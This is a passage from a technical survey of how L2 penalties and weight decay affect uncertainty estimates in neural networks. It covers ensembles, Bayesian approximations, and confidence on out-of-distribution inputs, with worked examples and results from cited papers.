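Jordahn and colleagues question whether penalising the mean is the right remedy, because tuning the penalties is often impractical for large models and very large networks can predict well even after fitting every training target. Instead, they fit the mean without penalising it, then fit the variance on held-out points. The errors on those points do not vanish, so the variance should not collapse.

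One method adds a linear variance predictor to each of several layers of the trained network and combines the results. On one molecular energy, it reached a test loss of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for an ordinary mean-and-variance network after rescaling. On a closely related energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for the method to outperform the networks trained the usual way.

An L2 penalty still matters for the variance predictor, especially when the predictor is flexible. With the linear predictors, the loss was almost the same for weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01, but rose to −0.42 at 10. When a small MLP replaced them, the loss was 6.3 at a weight decay of 0.0001 and −1.7 at 1, so the MLP needed a strong penalty even on held-out data.

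Another option is to penalise the predicted standard deviation, σ. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) adds the term −(a − 1) log σ + bσ at each training point, which corresponds to a Gamma prior on σ. If this term has the same weight as the likelihood and the mean fits a target exactly, the best σ is (a − 2)/b for a above 2, rather than zero. But this penalty also applies only at the training inputs.

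### Good held-out results and unfamiliar inputs

None of these methods for choosing a penalty or fitting a variance tests the error bars away from the data. In the simulations of Wong-Toi and colleagues, for example, the test points covered the same range as the training points. Their field theory does not cover gaps in the data either, because it assumes that the data density p(x) is positive everywhere. Where p(x) is zero, both the fit term and the penalties disappear from the objective. They also state that their 2024 models account only for noise, not for epistemic uncertainty.

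In the two-parameter model, as in the earlier one-unit example, a stronger penalty widens the error bar equally at every input. When the slope drops, the prediction at x = 10 falls from 19.7, with an error bar of 0.1, to 4.4, with an error bar of 1.6. The wider error bar is about right if the true function levels off at 2. If the true function is the line 2x, the prediction is off by three error bars before the drop and ten after it.

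Jordahn and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs using 10,000 molecules from a different dataset. They scored each method by the probability that it predicts a larger variance for an unfamiliar molecule than for a familiar test molecule, so 0.5 is chance. On the energy where their method had the better held-out loss, it scored 0.71 and the ordinary network scored 0.91. On another energy, their method scored 0.87 and the ordinary network scored 0.68. A third method, which stops the variance from influencing what the network learns, scored 0.40 on that second energy, so it tended to give unfamiliar molecules narrower error bars than familiar ones.

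A high score shows that the error bars are wider on unfamiliar molecules, but they may still be too narrow. These networks also add up a variance for each atom, so differences in molecule size could explain part of the separation.

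## Ensembles and Bayesian averaging: when an L2 penalty makes networks agree too much

Separately trained networks can disagree wherever the data leave their predictions undetermined, so ensemble spread can measure epistemic uncertainty. An L2 penalty centred on zero pulls every network's undetermined weights to the same value. The networks then agree even on inputs about which the data contain no information.

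### Spread in the two-weight model

In the earlier two-weight model, f = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, and the only training point has features (1, 0) and target 2. Suppose we draw each ensemble member's initial w₂ independently from a distribution with standard deviation 1. Training without a penalty never changes w₂, so the ensemble spread is 0 at the training point, 0.3 at features (1, 0.3) and 1 at (0, 1). The spread grows as the input moves in the direction the data do not cover, at a rate set by the initialisation.

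With an L2 penalty of any strength λ > 0, every member converges to w₂ = 0, and the spread is 0 at every input. If the true value at (0, 1) is 5, every member predicts 0, so the spread is 0 even though the error is 5. Before training converges, the spread depends on the number of steps. At λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread at (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.14 after 1,000 steps and to about two billionths after 10,000.

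A Bayesian posterior treats the penalty as a prior and keeps its width. If the noise has variance 1, half the squared error is the negative log-likelihood, so the penalty λ‖w‖² on the squared error corresponds to a prior variance of 1/λ for each weight. The posterior is

$$w_1 \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{2}{1+\lambda},\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right), \qquad w_2 \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\; \frac1\lambda\right).$$

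| λ | Spread of the L2 ensemble at (0, 1) | Posterior standard deviation at (0, 1) | Posterior standard deviation at the training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0995 |

If the true value at (0, 1) is 5, the posterior mean of 0 is wrong by half a standard deviation at λ = 0.01, by five at λ = 1 and by fifty at λ = 100. A very strong penalty makes even the exact posterior overconfident, because it corresponds to a prior that almost rules out large weights. With a weak penalty the posterior is wide, but the L2 ensemble still has no spread, because all its members are at the same posterior peak. The penalised loss of a real MLP has many minima, so ensembles of MLPs usually keep some spread.

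### Pulling each network towards its own random point

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed a small change to the penalty. Each member j draws its own anchor, a random set of weights from the prior, and the penalty applies to the distance from that anchor instead of the distance from zero. In the two-weight model, with anchor (a₁, a₂), a member minimises

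$$(w_1-2)^2 + \lambda\big[(w_1-a_1)^2+(w_2-a_2)^2\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1=\frac{2+\lambda a_1}{1+\lambda},\quad w_2=a_2.$$

The anchors have variance 1/λ, so the spread at (0, 1) equals the posterior's standard deviation there. At the training point the spread is √λ/(1 + λ), which is smaller than the posterior's. At λ = 1 it is 0.5 instead of 0.71, and at λ = 0.01 it is 0.099 instead of 0.995.

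Pearce and colleagues proved that whenever the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian functions of the weights, an anchored ensemble has the right centre but usually too little variance. It is exact for weights that don't affect the fit to the data, such as the output weight of a hidden unit that is off at every training point. Adding random noise to each member's targets would correct the variance in linear regression, but not in neural networks.

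One experiment compared three kinds of ensemble, each with ten networks of 1,000 ReLU units, on 20 noisy points of a sine wave. Without a penalty, the networks were diverse but overfitted the noise. A penalty centred on zero drew them towards a single solution. The anchored networks closely approximated the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network. This posterior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any inputs are jointly Gaussian.

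A second test used six points from y = x sin 5x, at x = −0.8, −0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. In the middle of the widest gap, between −0.8 and −0.1, the true value is 0.35, but a straight line between the two points gives −0.28. The difference is about 20 times the assumed noise, so good error bars have to widen in the gap.

The comparison covered ReLU and sigmoid networks with 100 hidden units, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process as the reference. Compared visually, an anchored ensemble of ten networks closely matched this reference with both activations, while mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout captured the uncertainty between the points poorly. On a housing dataset, the researchers measured the ensemble's difference from the exact posterior. The difference shrank as the networks became wider and more numerous, but a little remained even with 40 networks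 of 1,024 units.

### Lower confidence and more agreement from the same penalty

An ensemble of classifiers usually averages its members' softmax probabilities. An L2 penalty makes each member less confident, which lowers the ensemble's confidence, but it also makes the members more likely to choose the same class, which raises it.

Both effects appear in the image experiments of Pearce and colleagues, who counted how often the average of five networks gave some class a probability of at least 90%. Lower is better, since none of these inputs belonged to a class that the networks had learned:

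| Trained on | Tested on | No penalty | L2 penalty | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Two classes left out of training | 33.0% | 29.6% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten digits | 27.5% | 18.8% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A few pixels of very large value | 38.0% | 59.8% | 11.8% |
| Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
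| Clothing | A few pixels of very large value | 4.8% | 17.4% | 0.6% |

The L2 penalty lowered the share of confident predictions on real images but raised it on the inputs with a few very large pixel values, by a factor of 1.6 for one training set and 3.6 for the other.

Those inputs are the closest in this test to the far-away limit described by Hein and colleagues, where every ReLU classifier is nearly certain. If five members each give almost 100% to one class, their average exceeds 90% only when all five predict the same class. If one predicts a different class, the average is about 80%. Reducing a member's logits a little makes no difference at these inputs, so only disagreement can lower the ensemble's confidence.

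The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The CIFAR-10 networks without a penalty had half as many passes through the data as those with an L2 penalty, because the researchers wanted the ensembles to have similar accuracy and confidence on familiar images. This difference in training may also have affected how much the networks agreed.

### Rewarding large weights

A more drastic way to keep networks from agreeing is to reverse the sign of the penalty. In Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE), de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, trained each member on

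$$J(\theta) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\theta_k^2, \qquad \kappa=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } J(\theta)\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where d is the number of weights and τ is the largest acceptable training loss. The reward for large weights applies only while the network fits the data well enough. If the weights grow so much that the loss exceeds τ, ordinary training resumes until the fit recovers.

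The reward mostly enlarges weights that the data constrain weakly. For a linear model, and assuming that the members' weights vary independently around the true ones, de Mathelin and colleagues derived the variance of each weight across the ensemble:

$$\sigma_k^2 = \max\!\left(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^{*2},\; 0\right).$$

Here s_k² is the average squared size of feature k in the training data, θ*_k is the true weight, and the constant c grows with τ. If both true weights are small, the weights on a feature with typical size 0.1 vary ten times as much as those on a feature with typical size 1. An input that is unusual in the smaller feature therefore produces a large spread.

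In the two-weight model, s₂ is zero and the formula gives an infinite variance. In practice, the reward pushes w₂ away from zero for as long as training runs, upwards in members that started above zero and downwards in the rest. The spread at (0, 1) therefore grows until training stops. With a standard L2 penalty, the spread also depends on when training stops, but it shrinks as training continues.

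In a one-dimensional regression test, each ensemble had 20 networks. DARE's error bars widened at every input away from the training data, while those of an ordinary ensemble stayed narrow in some places. The paper shows this result only as a plot. A larger test used networks that counted vehicles in street-camera images. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Change in the images | Ordinary ensemble, familiar images | DARE, familiar images | Ordinary ensemble, changed images | DARE, changed images |
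|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 1.03 | 1.18 | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| Large buses blocking the view | 0.89 | 1.06 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Bad weather | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.33 |

DARE did slightly worse on familiar images and much better on new cameras, although its score on new cameras was still three times its score on familiar images. It did not improve the likelihood in bad weather. Anchored ensembles scored 6.03 on new cameras, about the same as ordinary ensembles. The researchers had chosen the anchors' variance and the penalty strength on held-out data, and they could not tell from familiar images how much spread new cameras require.

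DARE failed in ordinary classifiers. De Mathelin and colleagues explain that larger weights produce larger logits, which softmax turns into more confidence instead of more visible disagreement between the networks. Convolutional layers were also a problem because the data leave fewer of their weights unconstrained. They therefore removed the softmax, trained with squared error and, for photographs, applied DARE only to fully connected layers on top of a pretrained network.

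With these changes, the score for separating handwritten digits from the clothing the networks were trained on rose from 62.7 to 97.4, where 50 is chance. But an ordinary ensemble trained with squared error already scored 93.0, so most of the gain came from the new loss. Accuracy on clothing fell from 89.2% to 87.2%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score for detecting the similar photographs in CIFAR-100 fell from 86.4 to 82.7.

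### Where the spread of wide networks comes from

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives an exact formula for ensemble spread in the limit of infinite width. The kernel is the same for every member, so networks trained to zero squared error without a penalty differ only in their initial outputs f₀. By the earlier formula for such a network's predictions, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \operatorname{Var}\big[f_0(x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} f_0(X)\big].$$

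This variance is zero at the training points. It depends on where the training inputs are but not on the targets y, so an ensemble fitted to a smooth curve has exactly the same spread as one fitted to random numbers at the same inputs.

A finite-width network has a second source of variation, because its random starting weights also make the kernel slightly random. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width and does depend on the targets. On a toy problem with two inputs, the variance from the initial outputs varied with the distance to the training points, while the variance from the kernel varied with the angle.

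They also separated the two sources in trained networks. Subtracting each network's initial output from its predictions leaves only the variation in the kernel. To keep only the variation in initial outputs, they started all the members from the same weights and gave each one a different random function as its initial output. For MLPs trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, the scores for detecting images of clothing, with 0.5 as chance, were:

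- 0.974 for the ordinary ensemble
- 0.924 with only the variation in the kernel
- 0.988 with only the variation in initial outputs.

The initial outputs were therefore the more useful source in this test. But for a large convolutional network trained with cross-entropy, removing them hardly changed detection of house numbers (from 0.900 to 0.899).

A penalty centred on zero removes the more useful source of spread in a simple case, where each member has its own random hidden layer and trains only its output weights. The penalised solution is the kernel ridge formula, k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which doesn't contain the member's initial function f₀. The members then differ only because their random features differ, and making the networks four times wider halves the spread. If the penalty is instead on the distance from the starting weights, the prediction still contains f₀, which still contributes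 to the spread.

### Larger networks can disagree less

Averaging predictions can also shrink their spread. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions in each group and measured the disagreement between groups. On images of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on, this disagreement fell sharply as the groups grew, and detection of these images as unfamiliar slowly got worse. The individual networks still disagreed as much as before, but averaging removed the disagreement within each group from the measurement.

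Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a wide network, whose output is a sum over many hidden units. The evidence comes from ensembles of MLPs trained on handwritten digits, with widths up to 128 times that of the smallest. The measure of disagreement was mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Score for detecting clothing |
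|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| × 8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% |
| × 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| × 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Disagreement about clothing fell by half, but disagreement about digits fell even more, so disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better than before. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs well even when its spread is a poor measure of the size of its errors. A fixed threshold such as 0.15 would flag the average clothing image for the narrowest networks but not for the widest.

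Kirsch links the collapse to NTK theory, saying that infinitely wide networks all reach the same function, so their disagreement vanishes. The variance formula above contradicts this unless the initial output is zero or training removes its effect. The measured disagreement also stopped falling at 32 times the original width. This is consistent with a contribution from the initial outputs that width does not remove, but the experiment did not separate the possible causes.

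### Agreement on a rule

Weight decay can make networks follow the same rule as well as give similar numerical outputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule.

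With weight decay, every one-layer model learned the counting rule. Deeper models could learn either counting or nesting, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay shifted two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting.

An ensemble of one-layer models with weight decay would therefore accept "))((" unanimously. If the correct rule were nesting, every model would be wrong. The training data fit both rules equally well, so the unanimity comes from a bias the models share.

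### A ceiling on confidence from the last layer

Bayesian averaging can limit a classifier's confidence far from the data even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved such a bound for ReLU networks in 2020.

Let the logit difference between two classes be w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and w has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. At a given x, the logit difference then has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. A standard approximation to the average probability of class 1 is

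$$p_1(x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) as before. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance, but so does √v, so their ratio approaches a limit. If s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then |m| is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and v is at least s_min‖φ‖². Under this approximation, confidence at any input is therefore at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi s_{\min}/8}}\right).$$

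For ‖μ‖ = 2 and s_min = 1, the ceiling is 96%. For s_min = 0.01, it is too close to 100% to be useful. A strong L2 penalty limits s_min, because the posterior variance in this approximation cannot exceed the prior variance, but the penalty also reduces μ.

The earlier classifier with two training points shows how these effects combine. Its logit difference is sx, and the points are x = 1 in class 1 and x = −1 in class 2. Far to the right, any positive slope gives class 1 a probability near 100%, and any negative slope gives it a probability near zero. The averaged probability of class 1 therefore approaches the posterior probability that s is positive. The λ in this table multiplies s² and is added to the summed cross-entropy:

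| λ | Prior standard deviation of s | Single most probable network | Exact posterior | Gaussian fitted at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 79% |

A stronger L2 penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. Under the exact posterior, this makes the classifier less confident far from its training data, because it concentrates the slopes around zero, where both signs are plausible. In the two-weight regression model, a stronger penalty instead narrowed the error bar, making the posterior more confident.

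The last column comes from the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior. At λ = 0.005 its predictions are much less confident than those of the exact posterior. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it extends to negative slopes, which have little probability under the exact posterior because they misclassify both training points. Some of the reduced confidence of approximate Bayesian methods may therefore come from the approximation.

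### Uncertainty in gaps depends on correlated weights

Error bars can be narrow in a gap between two clusters of training data even when confidence is capped far from the data. If the fixed hidden layer has no kinks in the gap, every function in a last-layer posterior for regression is a straight line there, so the posterior standard deviation in the middle of the gap cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two edges.

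Even with kinks in the gap, the approximation can discard the uncertainty. Take three ReLU units with kinks at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, between the clusters of the earlier diagram, and change their output weights by t, −2t and t. The function changes by

$$t\,\big[\max(0,x+0.5) - 2\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-0.5)\big],$$

which is a triangular bump of height t/2 at x = 0 and is exactly zero outside the gap. No training point in either cluster constrains t.

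Suppose that each output weight has a prior variance of 1 and that the data on the right of the gap are three points at x = 1, 2 and 3 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. (The points on the left have no effect, because all three units are off there.) The methods then give very different standard deviations at x = 0:

| Method | Standard deviation at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.21 |
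| Anchored ensemble | 0.20 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.011 |
| Ensemble with an L2 penalty centred on zero | 0 |

Changing any one of the three weights alone would alter the predictions at all three data points, so the data constrain each weight tightly when the others are fixed. The predictions stay the same only if the weights change together in a coordinated way. Mean-field inference cannot represent this because it treats the weights as independent. The same limitation causes the overconfidence that Foong and colleagues found in gaps in the data. Pearce and colleagues also attribute the poor error bars of mean-field inference and dropout in their six-point test to ignored correlations.

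Another approximation starts directly from the null space, the weight changes that leave every training prediction the same. It replaces the trained network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, keeps the prior variance s² in the null space and sets the variance to zero in the perpendicular directions. If P is the projection onto the null space, the variance of a prediction is

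$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = s^2\,\lVert P\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2.$$

This is the exact posterior for the linear approximation in the limit of no noise. In the bump example it gives 0.20 at x = 0, and in the two-weight model it gives s at (0, 1) and 0 at the training point.

P is hard to compute directly. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, the direct formula involves a matrix with 500,000 rows and columns, which takes about a terabyte to store. Projecting repeatedly onto the null spaces of small batches avoids this, because a weight change leaves all the training predictions the same only if it does so for every batch. In trained networks, many directions affect the training predictions only slightly, so the user must also decide how small an effect counts as zero.

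Doubling s doubles every error bar but leaves the ranking of the inputs by variance unchanged. Testing how well the variance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs therefore can't establish whether s is right.

### Does spread measure ignorance or the choice of model?

One objection to all these methods is that their uncertainty reflects choices unrelated to the data. For example, rewriting the two-weight model as u₁(φ₁ + φ₂) + u₂φ₂, as earlier, also changes its posterior. With λ = 1 and the same prior on the u's as on the w's, the prediction at (0, 1) is 1 ± 1.22 instead of 0 ± 1.

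The activation function also affects uncertainty far from the data. Under a Gaussian prior on the weights, the standard deviation of a ReLU network's output eventually grows in proportion to distance, while a sigmoid network's stays bounded because every hidden unit levels off. The two exact posteriors in the six-point test therefore give different error bars far from the data, even though both were calculated correctly.

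Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared methods on simple two-class problems with two inputs, measuring uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability. Far from the data, ensembles of ReLU networks usually gave near-certain predictions with almost zero uncertainty. A Gaussian process trained on the same points gave probabilities near 50% and high uncertainty there.

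Some combinations of network size, learning rate and weight decay produced more uncertainty far from the training data, but those networks performed worse on familiar inputs, often much worse. Tanh networks sometimes became more uncertain far from the data without losing accuracy.

Near-certainty could be correct in these tests. In one dataset, both classes were centred on the origin and class 2 extended further out. At a distance of 80, far beyond the training data, a point was about 60 million times likelier to belong to class 2. A confident prediction of class 2 would be correct there, but it would still be overconfident by the stricter standard that the data must rule out other answers.

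In a further test, the two classes had identical distributions, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' predicted probabilities varied greatly with the training settings and with the direction from the origin. The members of an ensemble normally share their settings, so the spread of their predictions leaves out most of the variation that different settings would produce. If the spread had covered the variation seen in this test, it would at least have warned of the problem.

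As the objection says, an ensemble's spread measures ignorance only relative to a model, but this is true of every method. The exact posterior is the same as the prior in any direction that the data do not constrain. Anchoring an ensemble makes that prior an explicit choice, whereas in an ordinary ensemble it depends on the initialisation and the length of training. An L2 ensemble trained to convergence behaves as if the undetermined weights were known to be zero, which is a much stronger assumption than the prior behind the penalty.

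Data can inform the prior if the unseen directions resemble the seen ones. If a model has 100 well-determined weights with a typical size of 2, a prior standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable guess for the weights that the data leave free. Pearce and colleagues similarly chose prior variances for their regression benchmarks that made the training data probable and gave good predictions on held-out points. The same data cannot show whether the unseen directions resemble the seen ones, but measurements from a gap in the training data or from just beyond the training region would test this.

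## Why high-dimensional inputs often give cautious predictions instead

Image and text models often become less confident as their inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the models' predictions move towards one default answer, close to the best answer a model could give if it ignored its input. This is the main evidence against a general rule that neural networks are overconfident far from their training data.

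### The optimal constant solution

If a network had to give the same output c for every input, the best choice would be

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i),$$

where ℓ is the training loss and the yᵢ are the training targets. This is the optimal constant solution, and it depends on the loss:

- For cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%.
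- For squared error, it is the mean of the targets.
- For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and overall variance of the targets. That variance is usually much larger than the noise at any one input.

### How Kang and colleagues tested it

The experiments used eight training datasets: two general photograph collections, three sets of animals or objects, and one each of skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. Some unfamiliar inputs were corrupted versions of familiar ones. Others came from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. The image models were convolutional networks and the text model was a transformer. The three losses were cross-entropy, squared error and the Gaussian loss for a predicted mean and variance.

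Kang and colleagues measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the score is flawed, because a test set containing only one kind of familiar image would also score highly, although the network might handle it well.

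For classifiers, the distance from the constant was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With K equally common classes, it equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction. It is therefore zero when all classes are equally likely and largest when one class has a probability of 100%.

As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant. The trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures, with five training runs for each model. Shrinking outputs could explain this trend in classifiers, since equal logits give equal probabilities. But they would not explain why, in tests on digits and small photographs, networks with a variance output predicted larger variances as the images became more distorted.

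The text result is weaker than the others. To enlarge the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection could explain part of the trend.

There were also two clear exceptions. Digit images altered to fool a classifier had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the classifier's predictions for them were further from the constant. In networks that predicted age from faces, blurring the images moved predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it. The predicted age rose as noise was added, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

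### Less confident, but still overconfident

A prediction can move a long way towards the constant and still be far too confident. For the earlier CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues, average confidence fell from 95% on familiar test images to 80% on house numbers. A ten-class prediction that spreads its remaining probability equally is at a distance of 1.99 from the constant at 95% confidence and 1.36 at 80%. But 80% is still much too high, because none of the ten classes is right for a house number.

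The findings of Kang and colleagues concern the direction in which predictions change. They don't show that confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

### How the features shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the trend by what happens inside the network. Each layer receives features φ(x) from the previous layer and computes Wφ(x) + b before applying its nonlinear function. The explanation has four steps:

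1. Training makes each weight matrix W respond strongly to a few directions, which contain most of the features of familiar inputs.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie less in those directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller.
3. The same thing happens at later layers, so the input's effect keeps shrinking.
4. The biases then largely determine the output.

For example, suppose that each of four layers leaves the first of two features unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.3. A familiar input has features (1, 0) and an unfamiliar one has features (0.28, 0.96), so both start with length 1. The familiar input keeps its length, while the length of the unfamiliar one falls to 0.40 after one layer, 0.29 after two and 0.28 after four. If the final logit difference is five times the first feature, with no bias, confidence is 99.3% for the familiar input and 80% for the unfamiliar one.

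The more dimensions a feature space has, the less a random direction overlaps, on average, with a subspace of fixed size. In a 512-dimensional space, a random direction has on average only 2% of its squared length in a given ten-dimensional subspace. Unfamiliar photographs share edges and textures with the training images, so their features usually keep much more of their length in the subspace the network uses than a random direction does.

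Kang and colleagues measured these steps in networks trained on digits and small photographs, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as unfamiliar inputs. In the later layers, Wφ(x) became smaller as the distortion increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which W responds most. When they set the input to a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases from there on, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, as did networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

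The explanation also fits the exceptions, the adversarial digits and the faces with impulse noise, where features grew instead of shrinking. An adversarial search can find changes that align the features with the weights, so the output no longer depends only on the biases.

Other researchers have also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to have smaller features. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, call this a common observation and use feature size as part of a detector.

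### Why small weights favour a few directions

In deep networks, a preference for small weights is also a preference for responding to few directions. The earlier cost of a chain of single units, L|a|^(2/L), extends to a network of L linear layers, whose combined effect is a single matrix. If that matrix has singular values s₁, s₂, …, meaning that it stretches certain perpendicular directions by those factors, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

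$$L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

Suppose one network stretches a single direction by 8 and another stretches two directions by 4 each. With two layers, the minimum sum of squared weights is 16 for both. With ten layers, it is 15.2 for the first and 26.4 for the second. In very deep networks, using fewer directions therefore reduces this sum more than stretching them less.

The theorem of Kang and colleagues applies a related result to ReLU classifiers. It needs no explicit L2 penalty, because gradient descent on a classification loss can itself favour small weights relative to the margins. The theorem assumes:

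- two classes, an exponential loss, and gradient descent with vanishingly small steps
- inputs of limited length and layers without biases
- a network deeper and wider than another network that already fits the data.

They argue that under these assumptions each layer of the trained network is close to rank one, meaning it responds almost only to one direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most ε in that direction at any layer, the size of the final output is at most a constant times ε plus a term that depends on depth.

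Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs have small components in that direction. Their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it. If the depth term's constant stays fixed, the term also doesn't vanish as layers are added, so the bound need not be small even when ε is zero. Classifiers with many classes need more than one direction to separate the classes.

A separate result covers networks with a bias in the final layer. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points with the smallest margin. It therefore favours the more common class if those points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the proof does not show that they do.

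### Does weight decay strengthen the effect?

Weight decay should help produce cautious predictions if low rank causes them. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) studied the link between weight decay and low rank for a broad set of architectures, including convolutional and attention layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, until too much decay made the weights collapse altogether.

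Neither result measures how predictions on unfamiliar inputs change. Kang and colleagues used weight decay from 0.00005 to 0.01 in some of their networks and none in those trained on household objects, skin lesions and faces. Predictions moved towards the constant in both groups, so the effect doesn't require explicit weight decay. But the networks also differed in data, architecture and optimiser, so we can't tell from comparing them whether decay strengthens the effect.

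The closest thing to a direct test comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) treated classes from earlier tasks as out-of-distribution once they had left the training data. Soon after the task changed, the average features of the old classes had almost no component in the directions that separated the current classes, as was also true of classes the network had never seen.

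Their theorem concerns late training, when the features of each class gather around the class average and the output weights align with those averages, a state known as neural collapse. Training then changes features only in the directions that separate the current classes. If the average feature μ of an unfamiliar class lies entirely outside those directions, weight decay shrinks it according to

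$$\mu(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{\,t-t_0}\,\mu(t_0),$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay coefficient and t₀ is the step at which this phase begins. The weight w₂ in the earlier two-weight model shrank for the same reason, because the data had no effect on it.

The shrinkage can be slow. One of their image classifiers used a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and about 15,700 steps per task. Even if the formula applied from the first step, the average would still have 85% of its original size at the end of a task. With ten times the decay, it would have 21%. The features of individual inputs don't have to vanish either, because the theorem allows these features to vary around the average by an amount that depends on the size of the familiar classes' features.

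When Lanzillotta and colleagues varied only weight decay, stronger decay reduced feature sizes throughout, so the experiment does not show a larger contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They measured features and forgetting rather than softmax confidence. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) says that earlier proofs that weight decay is important for neural collapse rely on oversimplified models and leave out how the optimiser reaches a solution.

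A cleaner test would train the same network at several values of λ and compare how much smaller its features are on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs would not be enough evidence, since weight decay also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

### Changing the size of an input or its content

These findings are consistent with the proof that ReLU classifiers become nearly certain far along almost every ray. The proof concerns inputs that keep a fixed direction while their size grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images whose pixel values stayed within a limited range.

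Both cases follow from the earlier formula for a logit far along a ray, αs_k + c_k. The slopes s_k determine the prediction once α is very large. But if an input is of ordinary size and its features align poorly with the weights, the slopes are small and the constants c_k matter more.

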